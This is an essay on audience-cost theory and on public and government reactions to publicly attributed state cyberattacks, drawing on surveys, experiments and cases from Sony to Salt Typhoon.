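Snyder and Borghard found that audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises, in which the public already wanted a hard line and had pushed the leader into making the threat. India's border conflict with China in 1962 has some of these features. Politicians and newspapers had been pressing Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister, to expel Chinese troops from territory that India claimed. That October he told reporters that the army had orders to do so. If he had then backed down, nobody could have said how much of the anger was about his empty threat and how much was about the territory.

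John F. Kennedy is the best candidate for a leader caught by his own threat. In September 1962 he warned publicly that the gravest issues would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When American planes photographed the missiles in October, he told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that the United States didn't care. But he added that doing nothing, after announcing that he wouldn't allow it, would increase the risks. He was worried there about how Moscow would behave, not about voters. During the crisis he also agreed with his brother Robert that he would have been impeached if he hadn't acted. That might have been true without the September warning, because Soviet missiles in Cuba would have alarmed many Americans anyway.

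The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) studied about a dozen great-power crises in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* and found little evidence that audience costs had played a crucial role in any of them. He argued that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not seriously consider American domestic politics during the Cuban crisis. If so, Khrushchev can't have backed down because he thought voters had left Kennedy no choice.

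Statistical studies once seemed to offer better support. Several had found that democracies did better in international disputes, as they should if their leaders can commit themselves more firmly to carrying out threats. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined the data behind this result. The standard datasets contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. They included incidents such as border clashes and seized fishing boats, which often involved no demand. They also recorded whether the other country responded with military action, rather than whether it gave in. A country that didn't respond may have ignored the threat.

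Downes and Sechser then examined 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, which Sechser had collected for the purpose. A compellent threat is a demand that another state change what it is doing or face military force. Threats from democracies were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states.

### Leaders without voters

Democracies have no advantage either because audience costs do little for anyone or because autocrats have them too. Weeks argues for the second explanation, and her statistical tests separate kinds of autocracy that earlier studies had grouped together.

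She compares removing a dictator to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, and anyone who tries alone would have done better hunting rabbits. Likewise, a minister who wants the dictator gone will keep quiet unless he is confident that others will act with him. He can't safely ask his colleagues if the dictator runs the secret police, but he can if the secret police answer to a party committee or a junta.

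To be willing to remove a leader, ministers must also expect to keep their positions afterward. Nearly all top Soviet officials kept theirs after Khrushchev's removal. Many of the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie's ministers would have lost theirs, because he had raised them from obscurity and they had no support of their own. A leader who backs down may be able to buy off angry colleagues with money and offices, but Weeks points out that this is also a cost of backing down.

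| Kind of government | Can insiders act together against the leader? | Can foreigners see this? | Signals resolve as well as a stable democracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party rule, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Military junta, such as Argentina from 1976 to 1983 | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Personal dictatorship, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq | No | Makes no difference | No |
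| Some monarchies | No | Makes no difference | No |
| New democracy | Possibly | No | No |
| Unstable non-democracy | Possibly | No | No |

Her evidence comes from the same kind of dispute data that Downes and Sechser criticised, so it has some of the same problems. Takei and colleagues' respondents expected the same punishment for a dictator as for an elected leader, which gives her a little independent support. So do survey experiments in China and Russia, in which people also disapproved of leaders who backed down. But none of this shows that the officials who could remove a dictator care as much about his broken threats as survey respondents do.

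Other scholars have tried to directly measure the capacity to punish leaders. *Domestic Institutions and Credible Signals* measures it by whether alternative rulers are available and how hard it is to mobilise against the current one. One autocracy can therefore score higher than another, so researchers don't have to use democracy as a proxy for accountability.

### The bluffs that leaders don't make

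Defenders of the theory have a reply to the historians. Kenneth Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, argued that researchers can see an audience cost only when a leader makes a threat and then abandons it. Leaders who expect heavy punishment for backing down will either make no threats or carry out the ones they make, so researchers will see no punishment.

The historical record could understate audience costs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Twenty leaders are considering a bluff. Each would gain 6 points of approval if it worked and thinks it has an even chance of working. Ten would lose only 2 points if the rival called the bluff. They would gain 2 points on average, so they bluff. The other ten would lose 10 points if called. They would lose 2 points on average, so they don't bluff. A historian later finds ten bluffs and sees that five failed and the leaders lost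 2 points each time. She concludes that audience costs are about 2 points, although the average for all twenty leaders is 6.

Rivals' choices can also distort the record. Takei and colleagues note that a state may concede before any crisis begins if backing down would be too damaging for the opposing leader. The list of crises would then omit the disputes in which audience costs mattered most, making those costs look smaller than they are.

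This reply explains why so few leaders have been punished better than it explains why so few seem to have worried about it. If leaders avoid bluffing because they are afraid of voters, some of them should have said so to advisers or in their diaries. Schultz himself recommended looking for this kind of evidence inside crises. Snyder and Borghard did so and agreed with him that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but concluded that they do so mainly because an empty threat is bad policy, and that the fear of looking inconsistent is a minor consideration.

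The reply also makes the theory hard to refute, since both frequent and rare punishments would count in its favour. In *Still Looking for Audience Costs* (2012), Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu shared the critics' doubts but did not find the historical evidence against audience costs convincing. They argued that researchers need evidence that a threat affects events and evidence of how it does so, step by step.

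A more ambitious approach is to estimate the punishments that leaders avoided. Researchers model a crisis in which each government takes its audience costs into account when choosing whether to start a dispute, escalate or back down. They then estimate the size of each country's audience costs by finding the values that make its behavior in the model best match the historical record. Because leaders in the model anticipate punishment, audience costs can affect their choices even if no leader is ever punished.

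Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco (2018) estimated audience costs separately for each country in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*. They found that higher audience costs made countries start more conflicts. A government known to be unable to back down can expect its rivals to give way more often, which makes a dispute more attractive. The estimates depend on the model, though. If leaders stand firm because they care about the territory or fear looking weak abroad, the model could wrongly attribute this to fear of their own voters.

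Sawada and colleagues divide this literature according to what each study can establish. Much evidence is consistent with audience costs, including the work of Tomz, Weeks, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco. The evidence that the costs are typically large enough to commit a leader to fight is thinner. Their reasons for doubt include Snyder and Borghard, Trachtenberg, and a 2021 experiment that put audience costs in more realistic settings. They also refer readers to Hiroyuki Hoshiro's review, *Thirty Years of the Audience Cost Theory* (2026), and to Shiping Tang's (2026) attempt to combine the evidence from case studies using Bayesian logic. Under this logic, a case supports a theory to the extent that it would have been surprising if the theory were false, so a leader keeping a promise that she had good reasons to keep anyway is weak evidence for audience costs.

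The evidence from experiments and from past crises therefore conflicts less than it seems to. Many people do think less of a leader who makes a threat and abandons it, at least when nobody offers them an excuse for backing down, but their disapproval has rarely, if ever, visibly kept a leader in a confrontation she wanted to leave.

### From threats to accusations

The 16-point gap in Tomz's experiment is between a president who promised to fight and one who said he would stay out. A prime minister who only names the state that hacked her ministries has promised neither, so the figure doesn't measure how much public support she would lose by not retaliating.

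The figure is more relevant if a leader names the state responsible and threatens it with a specific response. Even then, it comes from a scenario in which one country conquers another, and voters may care less about a promise to retaliate for stolen files.

Attribution depends on intelligence that can change, so a leader who wants to abandon a threat can also use the excuse that investigators have become less confident. Levendusky and Horowitz's results suggest that many voters would forgive her. But she would cast doubt on her own accusation, and the accused government would bring up the reversal the next time she made an accusation.

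Some leaders instead promise restraint when they make an accusation, for instance by ruling out a military response. Levy and colleagues found that leaders also lose support for breaking such a promise, although less than for abandoning a threat. This would give them a modest reason to keep their word. Promises of restraint are the only commitments in these experiments that work against escalation.

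A leader who wants to convince a rival that she is serious may gain little by speaking in public. Takei found that public threats were only slightly more convincing than private ones, and Katagiri and Min found that American officials learned more from private messages. A government that accuses a rival in public presumably also has other audiences in mind, such as allies or companies that need to defend themselves.

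The rival may still think that she has committed herself. In an experiment by Takei and colleagues, respondents expected a foreign leader to suffer for an empty threat, even though they knew nothing about his voters. An accused government might make the same assumption about a vague promise of consequences and prepare for retaliation that its accuser never intended. This is only a possibility, because the experiment used an explicit military threat.

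After a government accuses another state of an attack, public anger at a weak response may matter more than audience costs, and it can arise without a broken promise. The experiments on threats can't show whether learning the attacker's name makes more people want a tough policy, because all participants know from the start who the aggressor is. Voters may also have different ideas about what counts as tough in a cyber conflict. *Cyber conflict & domestic audience costs* (2026) argues that public enthusiasm for cyber power gives leaders more flexibility in a crisis.

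## Does blaming a rival for a cyberattack make the public want retaliation?

Some evidence suggests that it does, at least in the United States. Whitt, Shkliarov and Mironova (2025) come closest to testing this directly, with surveys of 1,336 Americans and 2,000 Russians in 2021. Respondents in both countries generally preferred to de-escalate, but making an attack public raised support for escalation among the Americans.

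This fits the idea that knowing who the attacker was can make voters demand a tougher policy even when their leader has promised nothing. The leader does not necessarily have to give in, because most people preferred restraint to begin with. If, hypothetically, support for a harsher response rose from 20 to 30 per cent after the announcement, it would have grown by half, but most voters would still side with a leader who held back. The surveys also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which may have changed how the two publics see each other.

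Other studies have found similar restraint. Benjamin Jensen and David Banks described war games in The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog. More than 100 military officers and students took part, and those in the first round played China or the United States in a dispute over the South China Sea. They often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations. Jensen and Banks then turned the game into a survey of 800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent chose offensive cyber operations. Nearly half of the respondents therefore chose to escalate in some way.

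Jensen and Brandon Valeriano ran a larger survey for the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). The polling company YouGov asked roughly 1,000 adults in each of three countries to advise a fictional state, Green, in a crisis with its nuclear-armed rival, Purple. In some versions, a cyber incident had set off the crisis, and in some, respondents could choose cyber responses.

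| Country | De-escalate | Respond proportionally | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Escalation was the least popular choice in all three countries, and outside Russia it made little difference whether the crisis had begun with a cyber incident. But the proportional responses included sanctions and shows of military force, so many people who chose one also wanted Green to do more than it had done so far. More Russians than Americans chose to escalate. Whitt and colleagues did not find this pattern, so differences between countries may depend on the scenario or the year. Respondents always knew who the rival was, so the survey can't measure the effect of an accusation.

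### Deaths and damage

People's support for military retaliation depends heavily on whether the cyberattack killed anyone. In *Assessing the Public's Threshold for War over Cybersecurity*, Kreps and Das (2017) surveyed about 2,000 Americans on how the United States should respond to a Russian cyberattack. Some read that hackers had drained money from American banks, and others that hackers had caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants, killing hundreds or thousands of people. They also varied the size of the attack, how sure intelligence officials were that Russia was involved, and whether both political parties accepted that judgement.

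Support for airstrikes on Russia was about 32 percentage points higher after a cyberattack that caused deadly meltdowns than after one that stole from a bank. Roughly a third of all respondents supported airstrikes, so if the two groups were about equal in size, support was about 17 per cent after the theft and just under half after the meltdowns. The deaths made no difference to support for sanctions or for a similar cyberattack on Russia. Radioactive contamination may frighten people for reasons besides the death toll, so the 32 points may overstate the effect of the deaths alone.

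The size of the attack mattered much less. Increasing the victims from hundreds to thousands, or the losses from $3 billion to $30 billion, raised support for airstrikes by almost 4 points, which fell just short of statistical significance. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, also found no effect of scale. Support for retaliation was high regardless of the damage.

In experiments by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, summarised in The World's *Ladder theory* (2022), support for harsher responses rose as people judged an attack to be more severe. There was no sharp line between attacks that deserved a severe response and attacks that didn't. Respondents generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack. According to Inkstick Media's *Ladder theory*, the fact that hackers had attacked mattered more to people than what they had targeted or why.

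These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers asked about different things. Many people will agree that their country should hit back in some way after almost any attack, but they are more selective about when to bomb a nuclear power. A leader whose voters say they want "retaliation" may therefore be able to satisfy them with mild measures.

Americans also seem to treat a cyberattack as less serious than a physical attack that does the same harm. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found that people were less likely to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the two attacks were of similar magnitude. A "firebreak" here is a line between kinds of weapon that people are reluctant to cross.

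Hedgecock and Sukin suggest instead that people are less vengeful about hacking because they tend to learn about it late and without being sure who did it. They varied whether an attack was cyber or physical, how much damage it did, how certain investigators were of the culprit, and how long attribution took. Certainty and timing, which they group together as the attack's covertness, had the largest effect on support for retaliation. Equally covert physical attacks also drew less support.

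A confident accusation from their government will remove much of people's restraint if they were holding back because they didn't know who carried out the attack, but they will remain restrained if the reason is that they see hacking as a lesser kind of attack.

### How sure the public needs to be

In *Cyberattacks and Public Opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) tried to measure how much certainty people require before they will support retaliation. They showed 2,025 Americans pairs of scenarios and asked which course they preferred. In one scenario, for example, intelligence sources might be 70 per cent certain that China had attacked the United States, and in the other, 40 per cent certain that Britain had. The scenarios also varied the proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation. Varying several features at once lets researchers estimate how much each one affects people's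 choices.

Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker's identity fell. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* reports a threshold of about 60 per cent certainty for supporting retaliation, but it varied with the suspect. People gave allies the benefit of the doubt more often than rivals, so at 50 per cent certainty they leaned further towards retaliating against China than against Britain. This distinction mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

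Uncertainty about who carried out an attack therefore reduces public support for retaliation least when a government accuses a rival, because people already think the rival is the kind of state that would do it. A government that makes a public accusation is also likely to be, or at least sound, more than 60 per cent sure. If AI tools push investigators' certainty below that level, voters may not notice.

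In Kreps and Das's experiment, some respondents read that Russia was "probably" behind a cyberattack and others that it was "almost certainly" behind it, and the difference had no appreciable effect on support for any response. Jardine and colleagues expressed confidence as percentages, which are easier to compare. Governments usually publish phrases such as "moderate confidence" and "highly likely", so their statements are closer to the wording Kreps and Das tested. When an official carefully qualifies an accusation, the public may notice only which country was accused.

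Timing gives a government more control. Late attribution dampens support for retaliation, so a government that wants a calm public could delay naming the attacker, as the Dutch did for six months after catching the Russian officers in The Hague. But this works only if nobody else names the attacker first.

Withholding the attacker's name may not keep people from blaming someone. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, described an attack on American forces in Somalia to 735 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. For 245 of them, the attacker was an insurgent group with no named sponsor. When asked who might be behind it, 58 per cent suspected a state. Iran was the most common guess, with 44 cadets, followed by China with 29 and Russia with 20. The scenario encouraged this by saying that the insurgents had crossed the border into Somalia,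 and cadets study this kind of conflict. Still, people who hear only of "a sophisticated actor" may decide for themselves who did it, and they may not agree.

The cadet experiment mainly concerned deniability, which differs from uncertainty because a state may refuse to admit sponsoring an attack even when everyone knows it did. The researchers varied whether the attack was armed or cyber, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. In every version, the casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. Cadets were more likely to want to escalate after the more deniable attacks, but they chose less intense responses.

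On a ten-step scale of severity, a cyberattack by a proxy group might be at step 2 and the cadets' response at step 4. That response counts as an escalation in this study because it is more severe than the attack. If an armed attack by the Iranian army is at step 7 and the cadets also respond at step 7, their response is far more violent but doesn't count as an escalation. If the public thinks like the cadets, a government that blames a rival for hacking should expect calls for a response somewhat harsher than the intrusion, but far short of war.

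### Whom people believe

An accusation can only create pressure among people who believe it. In *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (2022), Leal and Musgrave reported two experiments on how Americans judge claims about who carried out a cyberattack. Democrats and Republicans disagreed, particularly about how much of a threat Russia posed. Survey researchers often can't tell whether such answers are sincere or "cheerleading", meaning answers people give to support their own side.

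Much of the disagreement between the parties looked like cheerleading, in which people answer to show support for their side rather than to report what they believe. Supporters of both parties reacted in much the same way when independent observers endorsed an attribution, and both responded much more favourably to independent experts than to the intelligence agencies. Democrats seemed to answer strategically when agreeing would have meant endorsing a proposal by Donald Trump, then the president. A government that wants the public to believe its accusation might do better to have outside researchers confirm it, though it would then find it harder to say later that the evidence was doubtful.

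Agreement between politicians also increased support for retaliation. In the experiment by Kreps and Das, support for sanctions, a cyber reply and airstrikes each rose by about 6 points when respondents read that both parties accepted the intelligence finding. This effect was small compared with that of deaths on support for airstrikes. Democrats were more hostile to Russia than Republicans were, but the two groups supported airstrikes at similar rates (33 and 36 per cent). Kreps and Das write in Good Authority's *Americans are united on retaliating against Russian cyberattacks* that they ran the survey in the last week of December 2016. Russian interference in that year's presidential election was dividing the parties at the time.

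Party differences sometimes persist. In a July 2021 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support retaliating for cyberattacks, by 8 points for sanctions and 13 points for airstrikes.

Polling after the SolarWinds hack measured the public's reaction to a real accusation that politicians disputed. Hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose software many American agencies used, and experts and officials attributed the operation to Russia in late 2020. The secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, blamed Russia, while Trump said that the media were exaggerating the affair. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports a poll of 2,500 Americans in which 42 per cent favoured sanctions, 42 per cent favoured some form of offensive retaliation, 9 per cent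 favoured a public denunciation and 6 per cent wanted no response.

Few people, then, thought an accusation was enough. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *SolarWinds Hack* found in January 2021 that Americans preferred sanctions to a retaliatory cyberattack on Russia. By then 61 per cent said they had heard or read at least a fair amount about hacks of American agencies and companies over the past year. In both polls, a leader who accused Russia and imposed sanctions would have done as much as a large part of the public wanted, though in the first poll a sizeable minority wanted more.

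### Interference in elections

The public might react more mildly to an influence operation than to an intrusion, because an influence operation usually kills nobody and steals nothing. The closest evidence comes from *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), in which Tomz and Weeks asked Americans about foreign attempts to sway American elections.

Respondents were more likely to condemn a foreign power's interference and want retaliation when it favoured the other party than when it favoured their own. Even modest forms of interference divided people in this way. But respondents rejected military retaliation even when their own party was the victim.

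If a prime minister accuses a rival state of running thousands of fake accounts against her own party, her supporters will be the most willing to retaliate. Opposition voters have less reason to want retaliation, and they may suspect her of using the accusation to discredit their side. If the fake accounts helped her party instead, the demands for retaliation will come from opposition voters, whom she will struggle to satisfy and who would not vote for her anyway. In both cases, the public is less united behind retaliation than it would be after an attack on a hospital.

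This evidence concerns operations that benefit one political party. A campaign that used cloned voices to spread panic about a bank or a vaccine might anger supporters of all parties equally. These surveys also don't show whether people would be angrier if they learned that AI had produced the material.

### A cyber reply as a way out

In the worked example of the prime minister who had threatened force, a limited cyber reply satisfied most voters, so she didn't have to fight. Shandler (2026), in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, provides evidence that voters are this easy to satisfy. Participants rated a president who had used either cyber or conventional force, and they considered even a brief, inconsequential cyberattack forceful enough to honour a threat of force. Shandler concludes that leaders can "escape" audience costs by launching a cyberattack that only looks forceful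 to people at home. If he is right, a leader who regrets threatening force can say that she did what she promised, without needing an excuse such as new information.

In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the United States retaliated with a limited cyber operation instead of airstrikes. The Atlantic Council survey also found some sign that people substitute cyber operations for military force. Among Americans who chose a proportional response, 110 picked a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 66 when they did. However, sanctions and private warnings also became less popular, perhaps because any added option draws choices away from the others.

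The public may take cyber operations more seriously than their effects warrant. When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked Americans how to support Ukraine against Russia, 68 per cent backed economic sanctions and 60 per cent backed a ban on Russian imports. Cyberattacks on Russia were less popular, and the organisation concluded that Americans probably saw them as closer in severity to sending troops. That would explain why a small cyberattack can satisfy people who expect force. But some voters would then find a cyber response too aggressive, particularly if sanctions were available.

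Sukin and Hedgecock point out that people who can't tell a trivial cyber operation from a serious one may accept a trivial reply from their own government, but may also treat a rival's trivial intrusion as a serious attack and demand a similar response to both. The same confusion that lets a leader satisfy the public with a trivial reply may therefore have helped create the pressure to retaliate.

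A secret cyber operation can't satisfy voters, so the government has to announce its reply or let the press find out. Once the reply is public, the rival's leader may come under pressure at home too. Shandler's experiment measured only the public reaction in the attacked country.

### Does the way out add to retaliation?

Whether the cyber option restrains a government depends on what the government would have done without it. In the earlier example, fighting was worth −3 to the prime minister's government and a cyber reply −1.5, including a remaining political loss of 0.5. If she does nothing, her loss is whatever support she loses through anger or a broken promise.

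| Loss from doing nothing | Best choice without a cyber option | Best choice with a cyber option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 2 | Do nothing | Cyber reply |
| 4 | Fight | Cyber reply |

The cyber option prevents a war in the bottom row. In the middle row it leads to an attack, because without it the prime minister would have accepted a loss of 2 and let the matter drop. Both results occur because a cyber reply is popular and brings the prime minister only a small loss.

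The table's implications depend mostly on which row describes most real accusations. The surveys suggest that few cyberattacks would put enough pressure on a leader to make war the preferred choice. Support for military retaliation rises sharply only when people die, and most intrusions involve stolen data. So having the option of a cyber reply will seldom keep a government out of a war, and will more often tempt it into unnecessary retaliation. Sanctions reduce that temptation because many voters would accept them instead.

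Repeated cyber replies may also stop satisfying people. Shandler's participants judged a single episode. If a government answered every intrusion by disrupting a few servers, voters might come to see this as routine and want something stronger after a serious attack. If the remaining loss after a cyber reply grew from 0.5 to 2.5, the reply would be worth −3.5, and the prime minister in the bottom row would go back to fighting. This is speculation, but Sagan had a similar worry about nuclear threats.

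*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) describes a disagreement among scholars about how dangerous cyber exchanges between states are. Pessimists pointed to attacks on hospitals, elections and Ukraine's electricity supply in winter, and to NotPetya, the destructive Russian program that spread around the world. They argued that states were coming closer to causing deaths and major destruction outside wartime. Optimists replied that none of these attacks had drawn an armed response.

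Valeriano and Jensen are generally optimistic, arguing that cyber operations give states a way to avoid military escalation. But in a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, they warned that American policies allowing pre-emptive cyberattacks could change the rules of cyber conflict and cause accidental escalation between great powers. They think cyber operations have been relatively safe because states have used them mainly for spying and political pressure. A government that launched a disruptive attack whenever its voters were angry would be departing from that pattern.

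Officials may be more cautious than voters. Schneider studied American war games held between 2011 and 2016 and found that government officials used offensive cyber operations only after conventional military strikes, partly because they worried about nuclear escalation. If officials share that fear in a real crisis, they will resist making cyber retaliation a routine answer to public anger. They will also be reluctant to use it as a way out of the crisis, because they consider it more dangerous than Shandler's respondents do.

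Sukin and Hedgecock doubt that a firm barrier separates cyber retaliation from force. They argue that escalation is usually gradual enough to stay among the milder options but can cross into another kind of force, and the cadets they studied showed significant potential for this. A cyber reply is therefore easiest to justify when the public is already demanding military action. After a theft of files, a cyber reply is more likely to escalate the dispute.

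### Wanting retaliation and punishing restraint

Most of these experiments used invented scenarios, and people who support airstrikes in a questionnaire don't have to live with the consequences. Kreps and Das's respondents did raise the danger of escalating against a nuclear power, but they weren't seeing news of falling share prices or soldiers leaving for a border. In a real dispute, fear could make people more cautious, or days of angry coverage could make them less cautious. The SolarWinds polls avoid part of this problem because the attack was real, but many people had heard weeks of argument about it before they were polled.

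The samples are also mostly American. The United States has more ways to retaliate than almost any other country, and its voters may assume that it can control what happens next. Canadians would have to consider whether their government could do much harm to a stronger rival, and whether its allies would help. The surveys in Russia and Israel give some idea of how opinion differs between countries, but they don't show how the British or the Canadians would react if their governments blamed a state for the attacks of 2026.

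A bigger difficulty is that people who want retaliation may not punish a leader who doesn't retaliate. Only 6 per cent of Americans in the SolarWinds poll wanted no response, but many of the other 94 per cent may have cared little about the issue and soon forgotten their answer. Participants in Shandler's study did judge a president, but one who had used force.

Some of the anger may also be directed at the leader, whatever she does. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* describes research in which people exposed to cyberattacks became angry at the attackers, at their own helplessness, and at their government for failing to protect them. This anger led to demands for vengeance, while people who felt dread lost trust in the authorities. A leader might retaliate to direct the anger abroad, but voters who blame her for weak defences may still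 not forgive her.

To measure how much approval a leader loses by accusing a rival and then holding back, researchers would have to vary both the accusation and the response. One group would read that the government had named a rival and then done nothing, and another that it had named nobody and done nothing. If approval was 38 per cent in the first group and 44 per cent in the second, naming the rival would have lowered a passive leader's approval by six points. A third group, reading that the government had named the rival and imposed sanctions, would show how many of those points a leader could regain through sanctions alone.

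## What did governments do after publicly blaming a rival for a cyberattack?

Between 2014 and 2025, governments that blamed a rival state for a cyberattack responded mainly with diplomatic expulsions, criminal charges and sanctions. None of eight prominent accusations in that period led to military force. The accused states kept hacking, and American investigators concluded that Albania's accusation had probably helped provoke another attack.

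In 2011, before any of its accusations, the United States published a strategy for cyberspace that reserved the right to answer hostile acts online by all necessary means, including military force. The strategy did not specify which acts would bring which response, so no president broke his word by choosing sanctions.

### Sony and the Democratic National Committee

In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at the American film studio Sony Pictures and leaked its emails. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show the studio's comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea less than four weeks after the attack, and President Barack Obama promised the same day to respond proportionally, at a time and place of his choosing. Two weeks later he imposed sanctions on ten individuals and three organisations, though the organisations were already under American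 sanctions.

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, call these sanctions "largely symbolic" and point out that North Korea had no comparable company for the United States to hack. Axelrod (2022), in *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, notes that Obama justified them by citing both the threat to free expression and the economic damage. North Korea lost internet access for several hours that December, but American officials never said whether the United States was responsible. North Korean hackers later stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and released WannaCry, a program that disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

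The second case began in the spring of 2016, when Russian military hackers broke into the network of the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the Democratic Party. CrowdStrike, a security company working for the committee, blamed Russia in June, and WikiLeaks published thousands of stolen emails in July. The US government publicly blamed Russia on 7 October.

Before publicly blaming Russia, the Obama administration had blamed it privately. CIA director John Brennan warned the head of Russia's security service in August. In September, Obama told Vladimir Putin to stop and threatened serious consequences if he didn't. Officials held off on stronger measures before the November election partly because they feared Russia would respond by tampering with the vote.

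A week after the public accusation, Vice-President Joe Biden hinted on television that the United States would send Putin a message, apparently through a covert cyber operation. *The Cyber Escalation Fallacy* (Lonergan, 2022) cites media reports that the administration considered retaliatory cyber operations but rejected them. At the end of December, Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats, closed two Russian properties and imposed sanctions. Few voters could have known whether the administration had acted on Biden's hint, because a covert operation might not have become public.

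Putin did not retaliate at first. In the summer of 2017, Congress passed a law by large majorities that added sanctions, partly for the election interference, and made it harder for President Trump to lift them. Putin then ordered the United States to cut 755 staff from its missions in Russia, and the United States closed the Russian consulate in San Francisco. The accusation had helped create pressure to escalate, but that pressure came from legislators and had nothing to do with a leader breaking a promise. In 2018 the United States also used a cyber operation to temporarily disrupt the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. Lonergan describes this as a response to Russian activity during that year's elections, so it was not simply a delayed response to the 2016 attack.

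### NotPetya, SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange

Russian military hackers released NotPetya in June 2017 through Ukrainian accounting software. Lonergan puts the damage at more than $10 billion worldwide, although Johansmeyer (2026), in *Small and Unthreatening*, argues that the financial harm was more limited and reversible than people had feared. Britain and the United States blamed Russia nearly eight months later, and the White House promised "international consequences". In March 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on five organisations and 19 people for offences including NotPetya and election interference. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020.

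Russia's military intelligence service continued its operations after the sanctions. A month later, the Dutch caught its officers outside the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague. The United States reacted more strongly that spring to a physical attack than it had to NotPetya, expelling 60 Russian officials after Russian agents used a nerve agent in England to poison Sergei Skripal, a former spy.

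The SolarWinds operation became public in December 2020, and Biden, then president-elect, said he would not stand idly by. American agencies said in January that the intruders were probably Russian, and in April the government named Russia's foreign intelligence service. The same day, Biden expelled ten diplomats, restricted American banks from buying Russian government debt, and imposed other sanctions. He said he could have gone further but didn't want to start a cycle of escalation. Russia expelled ten Americans in return and barred several officials from entering the country. Biden and Putin met in Geneva two months later. That autumn, Microsoft reported that the same Russian hackers were attacking technology resellers.

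Lonergan notes that senior American officials described both the 2016 interference and SolarWinds as acts of war. Even such grave language did not commit the United States to any response, because none of the officials had promised to answer an act of war with force.

The intrusions into Microsoft Exchange email servers brought an even milder response. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group in March 2021, and the United States, the European Union, Britain and NATO criticised China together in July. American prosecutors announced charges against four Chinese nationals on the same day, but for an earlier campaign. The American government imposed no sanctions, and Biden's officials said only that they had not ruled out further action. Chinese hacking continued, including the Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure.

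### Albania, the Czech Republic and Salt Typhoon

On 15 July 2022 hackers shut down many of Albania's online public services. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* connects the attack to Albania's hosting of a conference with an exiled Iranian opposition group. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, blamed Iran on 7 September. He had made no earlier threat. In the same speech he broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Albania also considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but did not.

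Within days of Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama blaming Iran for a cyberattack and cutting diplomatic relations, hackers attacked the Albanian police system that records border crossings. The FBI and CISA judged that Iran had probably carried out this second attack in retaliation for the accusation and the break in relations. Since Rama announced both together, nobody can tell which mattered more to Iran. Lonergan, Lonergan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Putin's invasion of Ukraine didn't rely on cyberwarfare. Here's why* that Russia and other countries have a long history of answering sanctions and indictments with cyber operations.

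In May 2025 the Czech government accused China of an intrusion into its foreign ministry's unclassified network that had begun in 2022. It promised no punishment. The foreign minister summoned the Chinese ambassador, and the EU and NATO issued statements of support. China denied the charge. In August it cut off contact with the Czech president, Petr Pavel, because he had met the Dalai Lama. Someone who only counted hostile acts after accusations could easily mistake this for retaliation for the accusation.

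Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that broke into American telephone companies, collected call records and targeted the phones of politicians, including Trump. Newspapers reported the intrusions in the autumn of 2024, and the FBI and CISA blamed China within weeks. Trump's incoming national security adviser, Mike Waltz, said that the United States should go on the offensive and impose harsher consequences on such attackers. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration imposed sanctions on a Chinese company that it linked to the group. The FBI said that by August the campaign had reached companies in some 80 countries.

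Journalists reported in December 2025 that the Trump administration had shelved a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, to avoid endangering the trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping had reached in October. Trump had never publicly promised those sanctions, and he had played down his own government's accusation. When an interviewer raised Chinese hacking in June 2025, he replied that the United States did the same to China.

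| Attack, accused state and year of accusation | Specific public threat beforehand? | Highest level of response by the accuser | Further escalation? |
|---|---|---|---|
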